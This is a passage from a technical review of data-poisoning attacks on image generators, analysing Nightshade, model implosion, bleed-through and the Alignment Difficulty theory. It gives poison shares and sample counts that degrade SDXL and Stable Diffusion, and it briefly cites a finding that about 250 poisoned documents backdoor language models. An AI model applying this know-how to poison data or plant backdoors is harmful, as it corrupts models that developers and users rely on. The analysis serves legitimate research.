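Bleed-through happens because a generator has to apply what it learns about one word to related words. Otherwise, it would need separate pictures for "puppy", "hound" and "husky", and it would handle rare words badly. The same process that applies true information about dogs to puppies also applies false information.

The protective effect of clean data supports this view. Clean pictures of related concepts make a concept harder to poison, so the effects of accurate data appear to spread between related concepts as the effects of poisoned data do. The gradual decline in the SDXL table also fits, since generalisation should weaken as concepts become less alike.

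Wu and colleagues provide more direct evidence that corrections spread in the same way. When they included correct dog data in the fine-tuning that poisoned "cat", the model drew dogs properly again, along with trucks and airplanes, although the added data showed neither. Resemblance to the antisemitic caricature fell by about 11% for dog prompts and 5% for cat prompts, so the correction even weakened the attack on "cat" itself. Clean pictures of cartoon cars, which are much less similar to cats, had no comparable effect, and the images produced for dog prompts were still about 80% similar to the caricature.

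On this reading, spreading to related concepts is normal, and the weakness is that a small amount of consistent false data easily overrides a large amount of true data. SDXL had been trained on many pictures of real puppies before the attack. If all of its training data had counted equally, 300 misleading pictures of dogs would not have stopped it from generating puppies correctly.

Ordinary generalisation may not explain all of the damage, though. False information about cats gives a model no reason to draw airplanes differently, so the side effects on airplanes look more like overfitting to a handful of images. Generalisation also doesn't explain the six-legged dogs in the Nightshade tests, because a model that had only learned that dogs look like cats should draw good cats when asked for dogs.

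The published failure rates can't separate these two kinds of damage. When an attack replaces dogs with cats, prompts for puppies should produce recognisable cats or kittens if the false content generalises, and distorted animals or unrelated objects if the model has lost ability. Both outcomes count as failures in the SDXL table. The measurements by Wu and colleagues distinguish them better because they compare the images with the attacker's chosen meme, and they show that the false content itself spreads to other prompts. A breakdown of what the failed puppy images contain would provide a similar test for Nightshade.

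## When many poisoned concepts degrade the whole model

A single attack on SDXL damaged a few dozen related concepts and left more than 1,900 others alone. Shan and colleagues then ran hundreds of attacks on the same model at once, each aimed at a different noun, and the model became worse at almost everything, including prompts that none of the attacks targeted. Ding and colleagues later named this model implosion.

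A handful of attacks doesn't degrade the whole model. When Shan and colleagues poisoned "dog" to yield cats and "fantasy art" to yield impressionism, with 100 samples each, both attacks worked in the same model. A prompt that mentioned both concepts still produced a coherent image of a cat in a roughly impressionist style.

### Implosion, bleed-through and model collapse

In principle, implosion and bleed-through are easy to tell apart. Bleed-through weakens with distance from the poisoned concept, while implosion reaches concepts that are unrelated to anything poisoned. With hundreds of attacks, though, hardly any concept is far from all of them. In the SDXL distance test, about 70 of 2,000 concepts, or 3.5%, were close enough to the poisoned one to suffer clear damage. If attackers pick $k$ concepts at random, the chance that a given concept has none of them within that range is

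$$(1 - 0.035)^k,$$

which is about 3% for 100 poisoned concepts and 0.01% for 250. Ordinary bleed-through from many directions might therefore drag down the whole model without any additional process. Real concepts cluster together, so the formula overstates the coverage of outliers. "Seashell", which is far from most other words in the text encoder's space, is a better test than "person" for this reason.

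Implosion also differs from model collapse, which happens when a model trains repeatedly on its own output. Ding and colleagues describe earlier work in which a model went through many such rounds, sometimes hundreds, and ended up with a distorted picture of its original data. Model collapse can happen without an attack, whereas poisoning relies on altered images from outside and does its damage in a single round of training. Evidence that generators decline as the web fills up with generated pictures is therefore not evidence about Nightshade, or vice versa.

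### Nightshade's tests with up to 1,000 concepts

Shan and colleagues picked nouns at random from the training captions and added 100 poison samples for each. They tested this on SDXL, which they trained further, and on a model trained from scratch on a million image-caption pairs. To score each poisoned model, they generated 20,000 images from captions in MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The poison shares below are calculated from the sizes of the training sets. SDXL has two shares because the paper lists both 100,000 and 50,000 clean pairs for its continued training.

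| Model | Concepts poisoned | Poison samples | Poison share | Alignment score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| SDXL | 100 | 10,000 | 9% or 17% | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| SDXL | 250 | 25,000 | 20% or 33% | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| SDXL | 500 | 50,000 | 33% or 50% | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| Trained from scratch | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.31 | 17.2 |
| Trained from scratch | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.29 | 22.5 |
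| Trained from scratch | 250 | 25,000 | 2.4% | 0.27 | 29.3 |
| Trained from scratch | 500 | 50,000 | 4.8% | 0.24 | 36.1 |
| Trained from scratch | 1,000 | 100,000 | 9.1% | 0.22 | 44.2 |
| Random noise | – | – | – | 0.20 | 49.4 |

With 250 poisoned concepts, SDXL scores worse on both measures than AttnGAN, a generator from 2017 that scored 0.26 and 35.5. With 500, its scores are close to those of a program that outputs noise. The model trained from scratch declines more slowly, and its alignment score with 500 poisoned concepts matches SDXL's with 250.

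The two models start from different clean scores, so they are easier to compare by how far each has moved from its clean score towards the score for noise. On alignment, SDXL has moved 46% of the way at 100 poisoned concepts, 69% at 250 and 92% at 500. The model trained from scratch has moved 18%, 36% and 64% of the way at the same points, and 82% at 1,000. It is reassuring that the same calculation with FID, which tests something different, gives figures within eight percentage points of these.

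The abstract of the Nightshade paper describes the result as disabling a model's ability to generate images "for any and all prompts". That description fits the scores at 500 concepts much better than those at 250, where the average score was 69% of the way to noise, which could still leave almost a third of prompts unaffected. The example pictures also fit this reading, since those for "a person", "a painting" and "seashell" get noticeably worse at 250 concepts and turn into what looks like random noise between 500 and 1,000.

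These averages also can't establish that the damage reached unrelated concepts. The paper doesn't mention removing captions that named a poisoned concept or a closely related one, and a typical photo caption names several things. Two of the three example prompts, "a person" and "a painting", are so general that attacks on "nurse" or "watercolour", say, could plausibly spread to them. Only the third, the seashell, is an example of an isolated concept.

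### Damage to concepts that nobody poisoned

Ding and colleagues tested this more directly. Four of the five authors had also worked on Nightshade, so this is a follow-up from the same laboratory, not an independent replication. They updated Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a fixed total of 50,000 image-caption pairs, replacing clean pairs with poisoned ones as they attacked more concepts. They used only 40 poison samples per concept and chose the concepts at random from the 500 most frequent nouns for objects. As the number of poisoned concepts rose from 100 to 500, generated pictures of a seashell and a balloon gradually became incoherent. The cross-attention maps for the two words, which outline the object in an unpoisoned model, turned into scattered noise.

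The researchers also prompted each model for 1,000 common concepts and scored the poisoned and unpoisoned concepts separately. They counted an image as accurate if its CLIP alignment score was above 0.236, which 90% of images from a clean Stable Diffusion 1.5 exceed.

| Concepts poisoned | Poison share | Clean-label: unpoisoned concepts | Clean-label: poisoned concepts | Dirty-label: unpoisoned concepts | Dirty-label: poisoned concepts |
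|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% | – | 90% | – |
| 100 | 8% | 71.7% | 81.0% | 65.6% | 63.8% |
| 250 | 20% | 62.5% | 60.4% | 43.5% | 42.7% |
| 500 | 40% | 54.8% | 58.4% | 34.0% | 37.4% |

Some of the unpoisoned concepts had synonyms among the poisoned ones, but these can't account for all of the loss. Of the 500 concepts that were never poisoned, 78.4% had no synonym among the 500 used in the attacks. If every image of the other 21.6% had failed and the rest had matched the clean model's 90% accuracy, overall accuracy would have been 0.784 × 90%, or about 71%. With all 500 concepts poisoned, actual accuracy was 54.8% for clean-label poison and 34.0% for dirty-label poison, so many concepts without a poisoned synonym must have got worse.

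Concepts that count as unrelated may still be weakly related. Ding and colleagues treat two concepts as unrelated if they are more than 4.8 apart in the text encoder's space, the cutoff from the Nightshade work. But in the SDXL distance test, concepts between 6.0 and 9.0 from the poisoned one still failed 22% of the time with 100 samples. So the poison for several concepts may still affect a seashell, even if it counts as unrelated to all of them.

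Comparing the poisoned concepts with the unpoisoned ones gives better evidence that the damage involves more than overlapping bleed-through. With dirty-label poison, the two groups are never more than four points apart, and with 100 concepts under clean-label attack, the poisoned ones do nine points better. If general failure were only the sum of many local attacks, the poisoned concepts should do worse than the unpoisoned ones.

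Poisoning a single concept ruins that concept but leaves nearly everything else intact, whereas a hundred weak attacks degrade the whole model fairly evenly. Ding and colleagues trained five models with one poisoned concept each, at a poison share of 1%. Accuracy on the poisoned concept fell to 11.6%, while unpoisoned concepts averaged 83.2%.

Shan and colleagues reported that 50 Nightshade samples corrupted a concept 70–80% of the time, but in the later test, 40 samples per concept left 81% of images of the poisoned concepts above the pass mark. Ten fewer samples are unlikely to explain this gap. The two studies used different models and different measures of success, and a hundred attacks at once may interfere with one another. Neither study tested these explanations. If the attacks do interfere, adding up the effects of single attacks is a poor way to predict their combined effect.

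### How complete the failure is

Ding and colleagues measured milder damage than the word "implosion" suggests. They also calculated a stricter measure, the share of images that meet thresholds for both alignment and visual quality. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, it fell from 88% to 47% with 500 concepts under clean-label attack, and to 36% with dirty-label poison. A tool that fails more than half the time is commercially useless, but the poisoned model still produced some images that met both thresholds.

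The results for SDXL support the same conclusion. Ding and colleagues found that, with 500 concepts poisoned at a share of 40%, 38% of its images still passed both marks, even though they used dirty-label poison, which did more general damage than clean-label poison in their main tests. In the earlier SDXL test, poisoning the same number of concepts at a broadly similar share reduced the model almost to the level of noise. That test used 100 samples per concept instead of 40, which may explain the greater damage, but the two tests were scored differently, so their results can't be compared directly.

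Pass marks can also hide damage. With 100 concepts poisoned, Stable Diffusion 2.1 was still 85% accurate on unpoisoned concepts, but only 29% of its images of those concepts passed the mark for visual quality, down from 95% before the attack. Many images from the poisoned versions were a single block of colour, and some of these probably passed as accurate. The share of images that passed both marks was 18% with 100 concepts poisoned and 12% with 500, so most of the loss in this model came with the first hundred concepts. Stable Diffusion 1.5 degraded more gradually.

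Ding and colleagues saw yet another pattern in models they trained from scratch on 150,000 pairs. The share of images passing both marks fell from 73% to 52% with 100 concepts poisoned, then to 47% with 250, and stayed at about that level with 500. The poisoned share of the training data is uncertain. They describe using 40 samples per concept, which implies 13% at 500 concepts, but their general formula implies 40%. On either figure, most of the drop came with the first 100 poisoned concepts.

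### How much of the training data was poison

Accounts of Nightshade usually report 100 samples per concept, which sounds small, alongside the number of concepts. At 250 concepts, that makes 25,000 poison samples, which is 20% of the training data if they are added to 100,000 clean pairs and 33% if they are added to 50,000. Ding and colleagues describe the earlier experiments as using 50,000 pairs, which favours the higher figure, but they also say those experiments used 40 samples per concept, while the original paper reports 100.

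To corrupt a single concept, Nightshade needed a far smaller share of poisoned data than the 20% used in traditional indiscriminate attacks. That advantage largely disappears when the goal is to make SDXL fail as a whole, because at 250 concepts the attackers had supplied at least a fifth of the new data. The follow-up study used the same 20% at 250 concepts and 40% at 500. A developer would have a serious problem if 40% of its newly collected data were poisoned by any method.

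The test that trained a model from scratch is more impressive, and its result is the most relevant to large commercial models trained the same way. Poisoning 500 concepts with 100 samples each made up 4.8% of the training data, and poisoning 1,000 made up 9.1%. Poisoning just 1% of the data worsened FID from 17.2 to 22.5.

In LAION-Aesthetic, which has 600 million pairs, 5% would be 30 million poisoned images. Ding and colleagues give the dataset's size as 120 million pairs, which would reduce the number to 6 million. Either figure is far more than one artist could publish, though not obviously more than a large movement could. Shan and colleagues report 250,000 downloads of Nightshade in its first five days. If each download led to 120 poisoned images in the training data, the total would be 30 million. But many people who download a tool never use it much, and only some of what they publish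 would reach any particular training set, so those who do use it would each need to publish well over 120 images.

The attackers wouldn't have to agree on targets. The tests used randomly chosen concepts, so thousands of artists who each poisoned whatever they happened to draw might resemble the experiment reasonably well. Their choices would overlap more than random ones, though, because many artists draw common subjects such as people.

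### Share, sample count or number of concepts

These estimates assume that the damage depends on the poison share. It could instead depend on the number of poison samples or the number of concepts they attack. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to keep the number of poison samples fixed and spread them over different numbers of concepts. Neither the Nightshade team nor Ding and colleagues did this in their published tests. In their main experiments they fixed the number of samples per concept, so attacking five times as many concepts always meant adding five times as much poison, which also raised the poison share.

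In the Nightshade experiments with 100 poisoned concepts, SDXL and the model trained from scratch received the same number of poison samples, but the poison share was about ten times larger for SDXL. SDXL moved 46% of the way to noise, about two and a half times as far as the other model, which moved 18%. At an equal share of about 9%, assuming the larger update for SDXL, the model trained from scratch was damaged more. It moved 82% of the way to noise with 1,000 concepts poisoned, while SDXL moved 46% with 100. This suggests that share alone doesn't explain the damage, unless training from scratch makes a model far more fragile.

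Ding and colleagues also ran tests on two image-classification datasets. These tests come closest to separating the effect of the share of poisoned data from that of the number of poisoned concepts. One dataset, CIFAR-10, has a training set of 50,000 tiny images in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. The researchers trained generators on it from scratch, adding 3,000 mislabelled images for each class they attacked. When they poisoned eight classes, the 24,000 poison samples made up 32% of the training data. The model still generated the two remaining classes correctly 87% of the time, compared with an average of 96% for the clean model, and the researchers concluded that it had not imploded.

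The run on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 500 dirty-label attacks used a similar amount of poison (20,000 samples, a 40% share), and accuracy on unpoisoned concepts fell from 90% to 34%. The poison differed mainly in covering 500 concepts instead of eight, which suggests that the number of concepts matters. But nearly everything else differed too, including the images, the starting model and the scoring. The CIFAR-10 results are also erratic. When only two classes were poisoned, accuracy on the other eight was just 62%, much lower than accuracy on the two unpoisoned classes when eight were poisoned.

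The results were more orderly on ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes. The researchers trained a clean generator on it, then updated the generator on 5,000 pairs, 50 from each of 100 classes. In a poisoned class, all 50 pairs were mislabelled. When ten classes were poisoned, or 10% of the pairs, the generator failed almost completely on those classes, but its accuracy on unpoisoned classes fell only slightly, from 73.5% to 72.4%. With 50 classes poisoned, accuracy on unpoisoned classes was 56.7%. It dropped to 19.0% only when all 100 classes were poisoned and the update contained no correct pairs.

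Poison samples made up 10% of the ImageNet model's update and had almost no effect on the rest of the model, while a share of 8% lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's performance by 18 to 24 points. The ImageNet update contained only 500 poison samples in ten classes, while the Stable Diffusion update contained 4,000 in 100 concepts. The number of samples and the number of concepts both fit this difference better than the share does, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

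One result counts against the idea that the number of poisoned concepts matters most. In the five models with a single poisoned concept, a poison share of 1% was associated with a loss of about seven points on unpoisoned concepts. With a hundred concepts and a share of 8%, clean-label poison led to a loss of 18 points. Per poison sample, the single-concept attack did more general harm, when the hundred-concept attack should have done more. Ding and colleagues regard the seven-point loss as minimal, and some of it might come from the update itself if their clean comparison model was not also updated, which the paper doesn't make clear.

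The choice of concepts to poison seems to matter little. When Ding and colleagues attacked the 500 most common nouns, 37.5% of images of other concepts passed both marks, compared with 39% when they attacked the nouns ranked 1,501 to 2,000 by frequency. A single concept is easier to corrupt if it is rare, but the general damage apparently doesn't depend much on the ratio of poisoned to clean images for each target.

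A fairly simple test could separate the effect of the number of poisoned concepts from that of the total amount of poison. With 20,000 poison samples in an update of 50,000 pairs, researchers could put 4,000 samples on each of five concepts in one model and 40 on each of 500 in another. If the first model can still generate a seashell and the second can't, the number of concepts matters. If neither can, the amount of poison is probably enough to explain the damage. Repeating both runs with ten times as many clean pairs would show whether the poison's share of the data matters separately from the number of poison samples. Ding and colleagues prove that Alignment Difficulty, their measure of how hard a training set is to learn, can rise with the number of poisoned concepts. But their proof fixes the samples per concept, so the total amount of poison rises too, and the proof can't separate the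 two effects either.

The model trained on a million pairs was badly damaged by 50,000 poisoned samples. Doing the same to a model trained on 600 million pairs would take about 30 million poisoned samples if their share of the training data matters, but still only 50,000 if only the absolute count matters.

A fixed count of 50,000 is the least likely of these possibilities, but no published test has tried to implode a model trained from scratch on more than about a million pairs. The linear relationship that Shan and colleagues found for single concepts suggests that general damage should become harder to cause as the clean data grows. In October 2025, Anthropic and its partners reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size they tested, even though the larger models had trained on far more clean text. But a backdoor is a narrow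 response that clean text hardly counteracts, whereas every correctly captioned image helps to maintain an image generator's general ability to draw.

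## Explanations of why the damage becomes general

It is not obvious why teaching a generator to draw cats for the word "dog" would also damage its pictures of seashells. When Nightshade's developers first reported general damage, they suggested two possible causes. One is that a diffusion model forms the coarse features of a picture before its details. Many concepts share those coarse features, so poison aimed at fantasy art might slightly harm all artwork. The other is that mismatched pairs make it harder for the model to learn how text and images correspond in general. They left both ideas for later work, and Ding and colleagues developed the second into a mathematical account.

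The simpler possibility is that implosion is only bleed-through to related concepts from many attacks at once. Concepts far in meaning from every attacked word would then be unharmed, whereas a breakdown in the model's overall ability to link text and images would damage them too.

### Training as the matching of two graphs

Ding and colleagues treat the training of cross-attention as a matching problem between two graphs, leaving out its layers and denoising steps. In the text graph, each point is the encoded form of a piece of text, and the line between two points has a weight that reflects how similar they are. The second graph represents images in the same way. Cross-attention then maps each text point to a point in the image graph, from which the generator makes its picture.

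The training pairs act as anchors. A photograph of a dog with the caption "a dog running in snow" ties one text point to one image point. Two principles help to place everything else:

- Feature-based alignment: a text should go to an image that a general-purpose measure already rates as a close match.
- Structure-based alignment: texts that lie close together should go to images that lie close together, so pictures for "puppy" should resemble pictures for "dog".

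Both kinds of measurement are noisy, and the anchors correct them. A poison sample is a false anchor.

The analysis also assumes that each text point corresponds to exactly one image. Real captions can fit many different images, as "a photo of a dog" does.

### Alignment Difficulty

Alignment Difficulty is a single number for a training set $T$ of $N$ image-caption pairs:

$$AD(T) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i} D_{\text{img:txt}}(x_i, y_i) \;+\; \frac{1-\alpha}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\bigl|D_{\text{img}}(x_i, x_k) - D_{\text{txt}}(y_i, y_k)\bigr|$$

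Here $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ its caption. The three distances are between an image and a caption, between two images, and between two captions, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The first average, the feature term, is high when captions fit their images badly. The second, the structure term, is high when similar captions go with dissimilar images, or dissimilar captions with similar images. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

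Ding and colleagues used CLIP for all three distances and set $\alpha$ to 0.8, which had worked well in earlier research on matching graphs. Difficulty still rose as they poisoned more concepts when they set $\alpha$ to 0.5. They interpret high difficulty as a sign that the training set contains a lot that conflicts with what a model would otherwise expect, and is therefore hard to learn.

Poisoning one concept hardly changes the difficulty. If the poison share is $\rho$, the difficulty rises by at most about $\alpha\rho$, which is 0.008 for a share of 1%. In the five single-concept tests, Ding and colleagues measured a difficulty of 0.444, compared with 0.441 for clean data. They conjecture that a model can learn such a set about as well as a clean one, so it learns the false association and keeps its other associations.

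### What the theorem proves

According to the theorem, if clean samples of different concepts are well separated, there is a way to poison the data so that Alignment Difficulty rises with the number of poisoned concepts.

The proof simplifies every distance to 0 or 1. Two images are at distance 0 if they show the same concept and 1 otherwise, and the same rule applies to captions. The distance between image and caption is 0 in a clean pair and 1 in a poisoned pair, so clean data has a difficulty of 0. Each concept has $n$ pairs, and the attacker replaces $m$ of them in each of $C_P$ concepts, using a different replacement concept each time.

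Poisoning "dog" with pictures of cats now adds to the total in three places. Every poisoned pair is a mismatch, which raises the feature term. Within "dog", the poisoned and clean pairs have the same word but different pictures. Between "dog" and "cat", the poisoned pairs have the same pictures as the clean cat pairs but a different word. Adding these up, Ding and colleagues get

$$AD \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha\, m\, C_P}{N} + \frac{4(1-\alpha)\, m\,(n-m)\, C_P}{N^2}.$$

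Both parts grow with $C_P$, which completes the proof.

A toy example has four words (dog, cat, boat and hat), a matching kind of picture for each, and ten training pairs per word. Poisoning a word replaces four of its ten pictures. The replacements are cats for dog, boats for cat, hats for boat and dogs for hat.

| Words poisoned | Feature part | Structure part | Alignment Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
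| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.080 | 0.016 | 0.096 |
| 2 | 0.160 | 0.028 | 0.188 |
| 3 | 0.240 | 0.040 | 0.280 |
| 4 | 0.320 | 0.048 | 0.368 |

The difficulty rises as predicted, but the number of poisoned pairs also rises, from four to sixteen. If the attacker instead has a fixed eight pairs, putting them all under "dog" gives a difficulty of 0.184, and putting two under each word gives 0.192. Spreading the poison makes the set slightly harder to learn, but nearly all of the difficulty comes from the number of poisoned pairs.

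The effect of spreading the poison shrinks further as the number of concepts in the dataset grows. For a fixed amount of poison $P$, the structure part can't exceed $4(1-\alpha)Pn/N^2$. When $\alpha$ is 0.8, this limit equals the feature part multiplied by $n/N$, the share of the data that belongs to one concept. In a dataset with 1,000 equally common concepts, the number of concepts attacked can therefore change the difficulty by at most 0.1%. The theorem is correct, but it gives almost no support to the idea that attacking more concepts matters apart from the total amount of poison.

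### From a hard training set to a broken model

The theorem is about training data, not models. Ding and colleagues present the step from difficult data to a broken generator as a conjecture. They propose that, with enough poisoned concepts, the data becomes too difficult for the model to learn. The model would then map each text to a weighted average of all the images associated with it in the poisoned data, and this average may not correspond to any meaningful picture.

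In the toy case with all four words poisoned, six of the ten pictures for "dog" show dogs and four show cats. A model that learned this perfectly would draw a dog 60% of the time and a cat 40% of the time. It would be wrong too often, but every picture would be clear. A model that couldn't keep the two apart might aim for

$$0.6\,x_{\text{dog}} + 0.4\,x_{\text{cat}},$$

where $x_{\text{dog}}$ and $x_{\text{cat}}$ are the encoded pictures. Nothing in the training data looks like that mixture, and the decoder has to turn it into pixels anyway.

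It isn't clear that a diffusion model would output averages. Its loss rewards averaging at each denoising step, but over many steps the model normally settles on one possibility, so it can generate many different dogs from the same prompt. Averages would appear in finished pictures only if that process failed, and the analysis doesn't include the denoising steps.

The conjecture also depends on resemblance between concepts, which the proof excludes by treating all concepts as equally distant from one another. Under the conjecture, data for one concept becomes entangled with data for others that resemble it or its replacement. Such resemblance also causes bleed-through.

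Ding and colleagues acknowledge three limits. They can't say at what difficulty a model implodes, because this depends on the model and its encoders. Difficulty values from different datasets aren't comparable. And the formula doesn't cover further training of a model that is already poisoned. A further limit is that they never measure a model's capacity to learn, so it is hard to test, independently of the damage, whether difficulty has exceeded that capacity.

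### Difficulty and output quality in the experiments

The main evidence comes from the updates to Stable Diffusion 1.5, with the same 40 samples per concept throughout. The last column shows the share of images that met the thresholds for both alignment and visual quality.

| Poison | Concepts poisoned | Feature term | Structure term | Alignment Difficulty | Images passing both marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
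| None | 0 | 0.514 | 0.149 | 0.441 | 88% |
| Clean-label | 100 | 0.520 | 0.148 | 0.446 | 66% |
| Clean-label | 250 | 0.531 | 0.145 | 0.453 | 55% |
| Clean-label | 500 | 0.547 | 0.137 | 0.465 | 47% |
| Dirty-label | 100 | 0.551 | 0.148 | 0.470 | 58% |
| Dirty-label | 250 | 0.608 | 0.146 | 0.515 | 42% |
| Dirty-label | 500 | 0.703 | 0.144 | 0.592 | 36% |

For each type of poison, quality falls as difficulty rises, a correlation that Ding and colleagues describe as strong. But the structure term falls in practice, contrary to their proof. They think this happens because randomly chosen replacements disturb the structure in directions that partly cancel out, and because clean captions and images already match in complicated ways.

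The whole increase therefore comes from the feature term, which is the average mismatch between captions and images. It rises by about 0.0047 for every percentage point of dirty-label poison at all three levels, as expected if an ordinary pair had a distance of 0.51 and a mislabelled pair about 0.98. In these tests, Alignment Difficulty is nearly the poison share in different units, so its correlation with quality adds little to the earlier finding that more poison does more damage.

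Ding and colleagues' description of the models they trained from scratch is consistent with a poison share of either 13% or 40% for 500 concepts. The feature term in that run was also 0.703. By the same arithmetic, a 13% share would have given about 0.58, so the share was almost certainly 40%.

Comparing the two types of poison tests the measure better, because they give different difficulties at the same poison share. Clean-label poison needs more concepts to do the same harm. With 250 concepts poisoned, it left 55% of images passing, close to the 58% for dirty-label poison with 100. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the lower difficulty of clean-label data. The difference in difficulty is in the right direction but is the wrong size to explain the difference in damage. Clean-label poison in 500 concepts produced a lower difficulty than dirty-label poison in 100 (0.465 against 0.470)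 but did clearly more damage.

The choice of CLIP probably explains the discrepancy. Clean-label alterations target the generator's own image encoder and have much less effect on CLIP, so the difficulty computed with CLIP would understate the mismatch that the generator trains on. Distances from the generator's own encoder might give a better prediction, but using them would give up the aim of one measure for all models.

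Small amounts of mismatch don't necessarily do harm. *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that training with slightly corrupted captions or class labels produced better and more varied images than training with clean ones. Scattered errors may be less harmful than poison that repeats one false association many times. Still, any such error raises the feature term, so a rise in difficulty alone can't be damaging. The damage must start above some threshold, which is unknown.

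The classification datasets show how much that threshold can vary. When Ding and colleagues poisoned eight of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, difficulty rose from 0.138 to 0.391, more than any rise in the table, yet the generator didn't implode. They suggest that ten simple labels are easy to learn even when many of them are wrong. On ImageNet, difficulty rose by 0.043 and performance on the unpoisoned classes fell by about one percentage point. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, difficulty rose by only 0.029, but performance on unpoisoned concepts fell by 24 points. Values from different datasets aren't comparable, so this doesn't refute the account, but it also means the number can't be used to forecast whether a new training set will break a model.

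### Unstable image encoders

Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL had the same difficulty scores as version 1.5, because all three trained on the same data and the scores don't depend on the model. The attacks still damaged them to different degrees. With 100 concepts under dirty-label attack, 58% of version 1.5's images passed both marks, compared with 50% for SDXL and 18% for version 2.1.

Ding and colleagues suspect that the instability comes from the image encoder and decoder, which translate between pixels and the latent representation. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has the same encoder as 1.5, but its developers fine-tuned the decoder on high-quality images, and SDXL's developers retrained both parts on such images. A decoder that has only handled good latent representations may turn a meaningless one into a block of colour, where an older decoder would produce a poor but recognisable picture. On this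 explanation, the instability amplifies implosion but doesn't cause it.

The evidence is indirect, mostly practitioners' complaints about the two models and the fact that version 2.1 lost visual quality much faster than alignment. SDXL also differs from 1.5 in its larger U-Net and second text encoder. Because versions 1.5 and 2.1 share an image encoder, an easy test would be to pass latent representations from a poisoned 2.1 model through the 1.5 decoder. If this produced recognisable pictures, the 2.1 decoder would be the cause of the damage.

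SDXL's size also raises a problem for the conjecture. A network three times as large should be able to learn harder data, so it should resist implosion better. With 500 concepts poisoned, 47% of SDXL's images were accurate, against 36% for version 1.5. But with 100 concepts poisoned, SDXL did worse, at 56% against 65%.

### Implosion as accumulated bleed-through

The rival explanation needs only overlapping neighbourhoods. The 0.01% chance of escaping 250 random attacks counts every concept within distance 9 of a target, but the outer part of that range suffers only mild damage, so a stricter count is useful. In the SDXL distance test, about 18 of the 2,000 concepts lay within distance 6, where at least two-thirds of images failed. The chance of escaping 250 neighbourhoods of that size is

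$$\left(1 - \frac{18}{2000}\right)^{250} \approx 10\%,$$

and with 500 attacks it falls to about 1%.

Failure rates allow a more direct estimate. With 100 poison samples and a background error rate of 5%, one attack makes an average concept fail more often by

$$\frac{5(0.71) + 13(0.64) + 52(0.17)}{2000} \approx 1.04\%.$$

If the attacks act independently, the share of images that survive $k$ of them is $(1 - 0.0104)^k$, which is 35% for 100 attacks, 7% for 250 and 0.5% for 500. SDXL's alignment score had moved 46%, 69% and 92% of the way to noise after the same numbers of attacks. The two scales differ, and the estimate overstates the damage because isolated concepts have fewer neighbours than average. Even so, bleed-through is easily large enough to explain the general damage without assuming that the model exceeded its capacity.

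The tests on unpoisoned concepts don't rule this out, because they count concepts as unrelated beyond a distance of 4.8, and bleed-through reaches well past that.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated poisoned and unpoisoned concepts with similar accuracy, which is evidence against simple accumulation. Overlapping damage could make the two groups equally accurate if it were so heavy that nearly every image failed, but with 100 concepts poisoned in a clean-label attack, more than 70% of images in both groups were still judged accurate.

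A second objection concerns the failed pictures, which should show the wrong object under bleed-through and noise under implosion. When Ding and colleagues poisoned one concept, only 12% of its images were accurate but 92% passed on visual quality, so most were good pictures of the wrong thing. After hundreds of attacks, most of the cross-attention maps they inspected showed scattered noise. For prompts with two objects, such as "a photo of dog wearing hat", the maps for the two words looked nearly the same, as if the model no longer distinguished them.

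The scores for whole sets of images are harder to interpret. With 500 concepts under dirty-label attack, 77% of images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 passed for visual quality, and 36% both passed for quality and matched the prompt. So 41% of all images were visually acceptable but didn't match the prompt, compared with 2% for the clean model. Some may be attractive smears, since the visual score measures appeal and not whether a picture shows anything in particular. Others may be good pictures of the wrong object, which bleed-through would produce. Sorting these images by what they show would help to decide between the explanations, but the published results don't include such a breakdown.

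The two explanations may also describe parts of one process, in which bleed-through spreads the false associations and the conflict between them produces the noise. Suppose that one attack turns "dog" into cats, another turns "wolf" into boats and a third turns "fox" into hats. "Puppy" is near all three, so bleed-through pushes it towards cats, boats and hats at once. These pushes partly cancel, leaving a mixture of several objects that is close to the meaningless average in the conjecture. The cancellation might explain why unpoisoned concepts fail less often than they would if the attacks acted independently.

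An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by poisoning 250 concepts, all from one region of the text encoder's space, such as animals. If bleed-through spreads the damage, the model should still generate furniture and vehicles correctly. If the poison exhausts the model's capacity to learn, those images should degrade too.

### Many altered concepts without collapse

Altering hundreds of concepts does not always make a model implode. In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight simulated attackers modify Stable Diffusion 1.5 one after another, adding 500 altered associations in total. On ordinary prompts, the final model was accurate 93.4% of the time, compared with 95.9% for the clean model. Its FID was 20.1, compared with 18.7. Human raters judged 96.6% of its images accurate, though only one person rated each image and the sample was only 100 images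 per model.

These attacks were backdoors rather than concept poisoning. The attackers trained the model themselves and tried to preserve its normal behaviour, which someone who only publishes images cannot do. The accuracy figures appear to come from prompts that name the altered concepts without their triggers, so they are weak evidence about seashells, though the small change in FID suggests that general quality was mostly preserved. The automatic scores also need some caution, because Wang and colleagues describe a pass mark that a quarter of a clean model's images should fail, but in their results only about 4% of the clean model's images fail it.

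Altering many concepts is therefore not enough to break a model. Older backdoor methods in the same comparison often did serious damage, and one reduced accuracy on ordinary prompts to 19%. The contrast fits the idea that conflicting meanings cause the harm. With a working trigger, "dog" still means a dog unless the trigger is present, so no prompt has two conflicting meanings. Concept poisoning gives ordinary words contradictory meanings, and an attacker who only supplies scraped data can't control how the model resolves them.

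## Whether poison works on other models and survives retraining

In most of the Nightshade tests, the researchers prepared the poison with a clean copy of the target model and tested that model soon after it had trained on the poison. An artist who posts an altered image online doesn't know which model will train on it, or how much more training will follow. Discussions of whether the poison would still work often use the single word "transfer" for four different questions:

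- Does poison prepared with one model work on another?
- Does the damage last if a developer trains the poisoned model further on clean data?
- Do old poisoned images harm a new generation of models?
- Does the damage return if a developer discards the poisoned model and trains a new one from scratch on the same data?

Poisoned images might do lasting damage to one model but have no effect on its successor.

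### Poison prepared with a different model

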